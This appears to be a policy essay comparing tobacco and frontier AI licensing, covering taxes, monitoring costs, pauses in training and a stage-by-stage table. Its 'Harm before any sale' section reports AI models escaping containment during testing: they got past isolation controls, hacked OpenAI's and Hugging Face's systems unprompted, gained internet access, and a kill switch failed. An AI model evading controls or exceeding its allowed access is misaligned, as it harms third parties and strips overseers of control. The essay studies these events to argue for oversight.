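Health ministries want people to smoke less, and a tax suits that aim because every cigarette does some harm. Few governments want people to use less AI in general. Suppose one AI request in 10 million is dangerous and a tax raises the price by 20%. If demand had the elasticity of −0.4 that the Federal Trade Commission's staff used for cigarettes, use would fall by about 7%. Out of 10 million requests, the tax would prevent about 700,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.07 dangerous ones. The number of dangerous requests prevented would be even lower in practice, because the higher price would hardly deter somebody planning an attack.

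General limits on sales have the same flaw, which means much of tobacco policy does not carry over to AI. But this makes little difference to whether licensing can work, since governments also license products they want people to use, such as medicines and pesticides. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American pesticide regulators require toxicity studies but can also grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions, so that farmers do not lose their crops. They also cite an official estimate that seat belts, which do not make cars any less useful, have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year.

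AI safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A licence that required such monitoring would make AI more expensive or slower, but unlike a general tax, it would direct the extra spending at the danger itself.

Refusing to license a model can also make people less safe. A model that finds security flaws can help the people who repair them, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to get advanced AI to these defenders before attackers have similar tools. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that delay has a downside. A licence could let vetted defenders use a model first. A tobacco regulator rarely faces this problem with a new cigarette, because smokers can do without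 another brand.

### Harm before any sale

An AI model can damage other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, whereas a cigarette in a company's laboratory harms almost nobody. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

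Meta reported a similar incident in August. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model that Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's access. A licence would probably require more outside testing, so it should also set security standards for the testers.

OpenAI responded to its own incident by pausing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Heath (2026) reported this on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

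A second pause soon followed when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the company's kill switch had failed. In October, Campbell (2026) reported the company's new rule in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

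OpenAI chose these pauses and could choose when to end them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whatever the plans for release. But the company's leaders can reject its internal safety group's recommendations.

Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to sell, so a licence to release models might never apply to it. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

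An AI model can cause harm before it is sold, and a licence that covers only sales would not prevent that harm. The remedy is to require permission earlier. Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules already govern research inside laboratories, whether or not anyone releases the results. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that making this documentation as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

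Careful internal use can reveal problems that tests missed, so a regulator should not require a model to pass every test before any staff can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the usual pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write better tests. A licence could allow a period of limited, supervised staff use and require the developer to report what goes wrong.

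Outside inspectors have begun to examine how developers use AI internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use themselves. In November OpenAI announced that it would place assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Developers have granted this access voluntarily so far, but a licence could make it compulsory.

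### One cigarette and one model

The table shows the practical effect of these differences by following an imaginary new American cigarette and a frontier model, such as OpenAI's Astra, from development to use. It includes controls that governments could introduce for AI, most of which do not yet exist.

| Stage | Where a licence could stop the cigarette | Where a licence could stop the AI model |
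|---|---|---|
| Materials | Hardly anywhere, since leaf and paper are easy to buy | Purchase of advanced chips or use of a large data centre |
| First version | No need to stop it, since samples harm few people | Before a large training run |
| Use inside the company | No need to stop it | Before staff use, and during it if something goes wrong |
| Manufacture | At the factory, which needs a federal permit | Nowhere useful, since copying takes hours |
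| Launch | At the FDA's decision | Before release to customers |
| After launch | At the shop, or by withdrawing authorisation | At the data centre, if the model is hosted |

A cigarette company can design a new brand in private but needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. If the FDA refuses, the brand will have harmed hardly anybody. If the FDA authorises the brand and later reverses its decision, shops can send back their stock and smokers can buy another brand.

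Astra's most important tests took place while the model was still inside OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. By 1 September, it had confirmed the critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A licence required only for release would have left these decisions to OpenAI.

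A training permit would have applied sooner, though on less evidence. OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale, which suggests a compromise. A regulator could likewise approve a large run in stages, as smaller runs produce evidence. This would be less reliable if abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which is one of the limits Anthropic acknowledges.

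After release, the regulator's power depends on where the model runs. If customers use it through the developer's data centre, the developer can withdraw it within minutes, faster than any shop could take cigarettes off its shelves. But nobody can take back parameters that customers have downloaded. Since the regulator could not reverse a mistaken approval, publishing the parameters should need separate permission, with a stricter test than hosted release.
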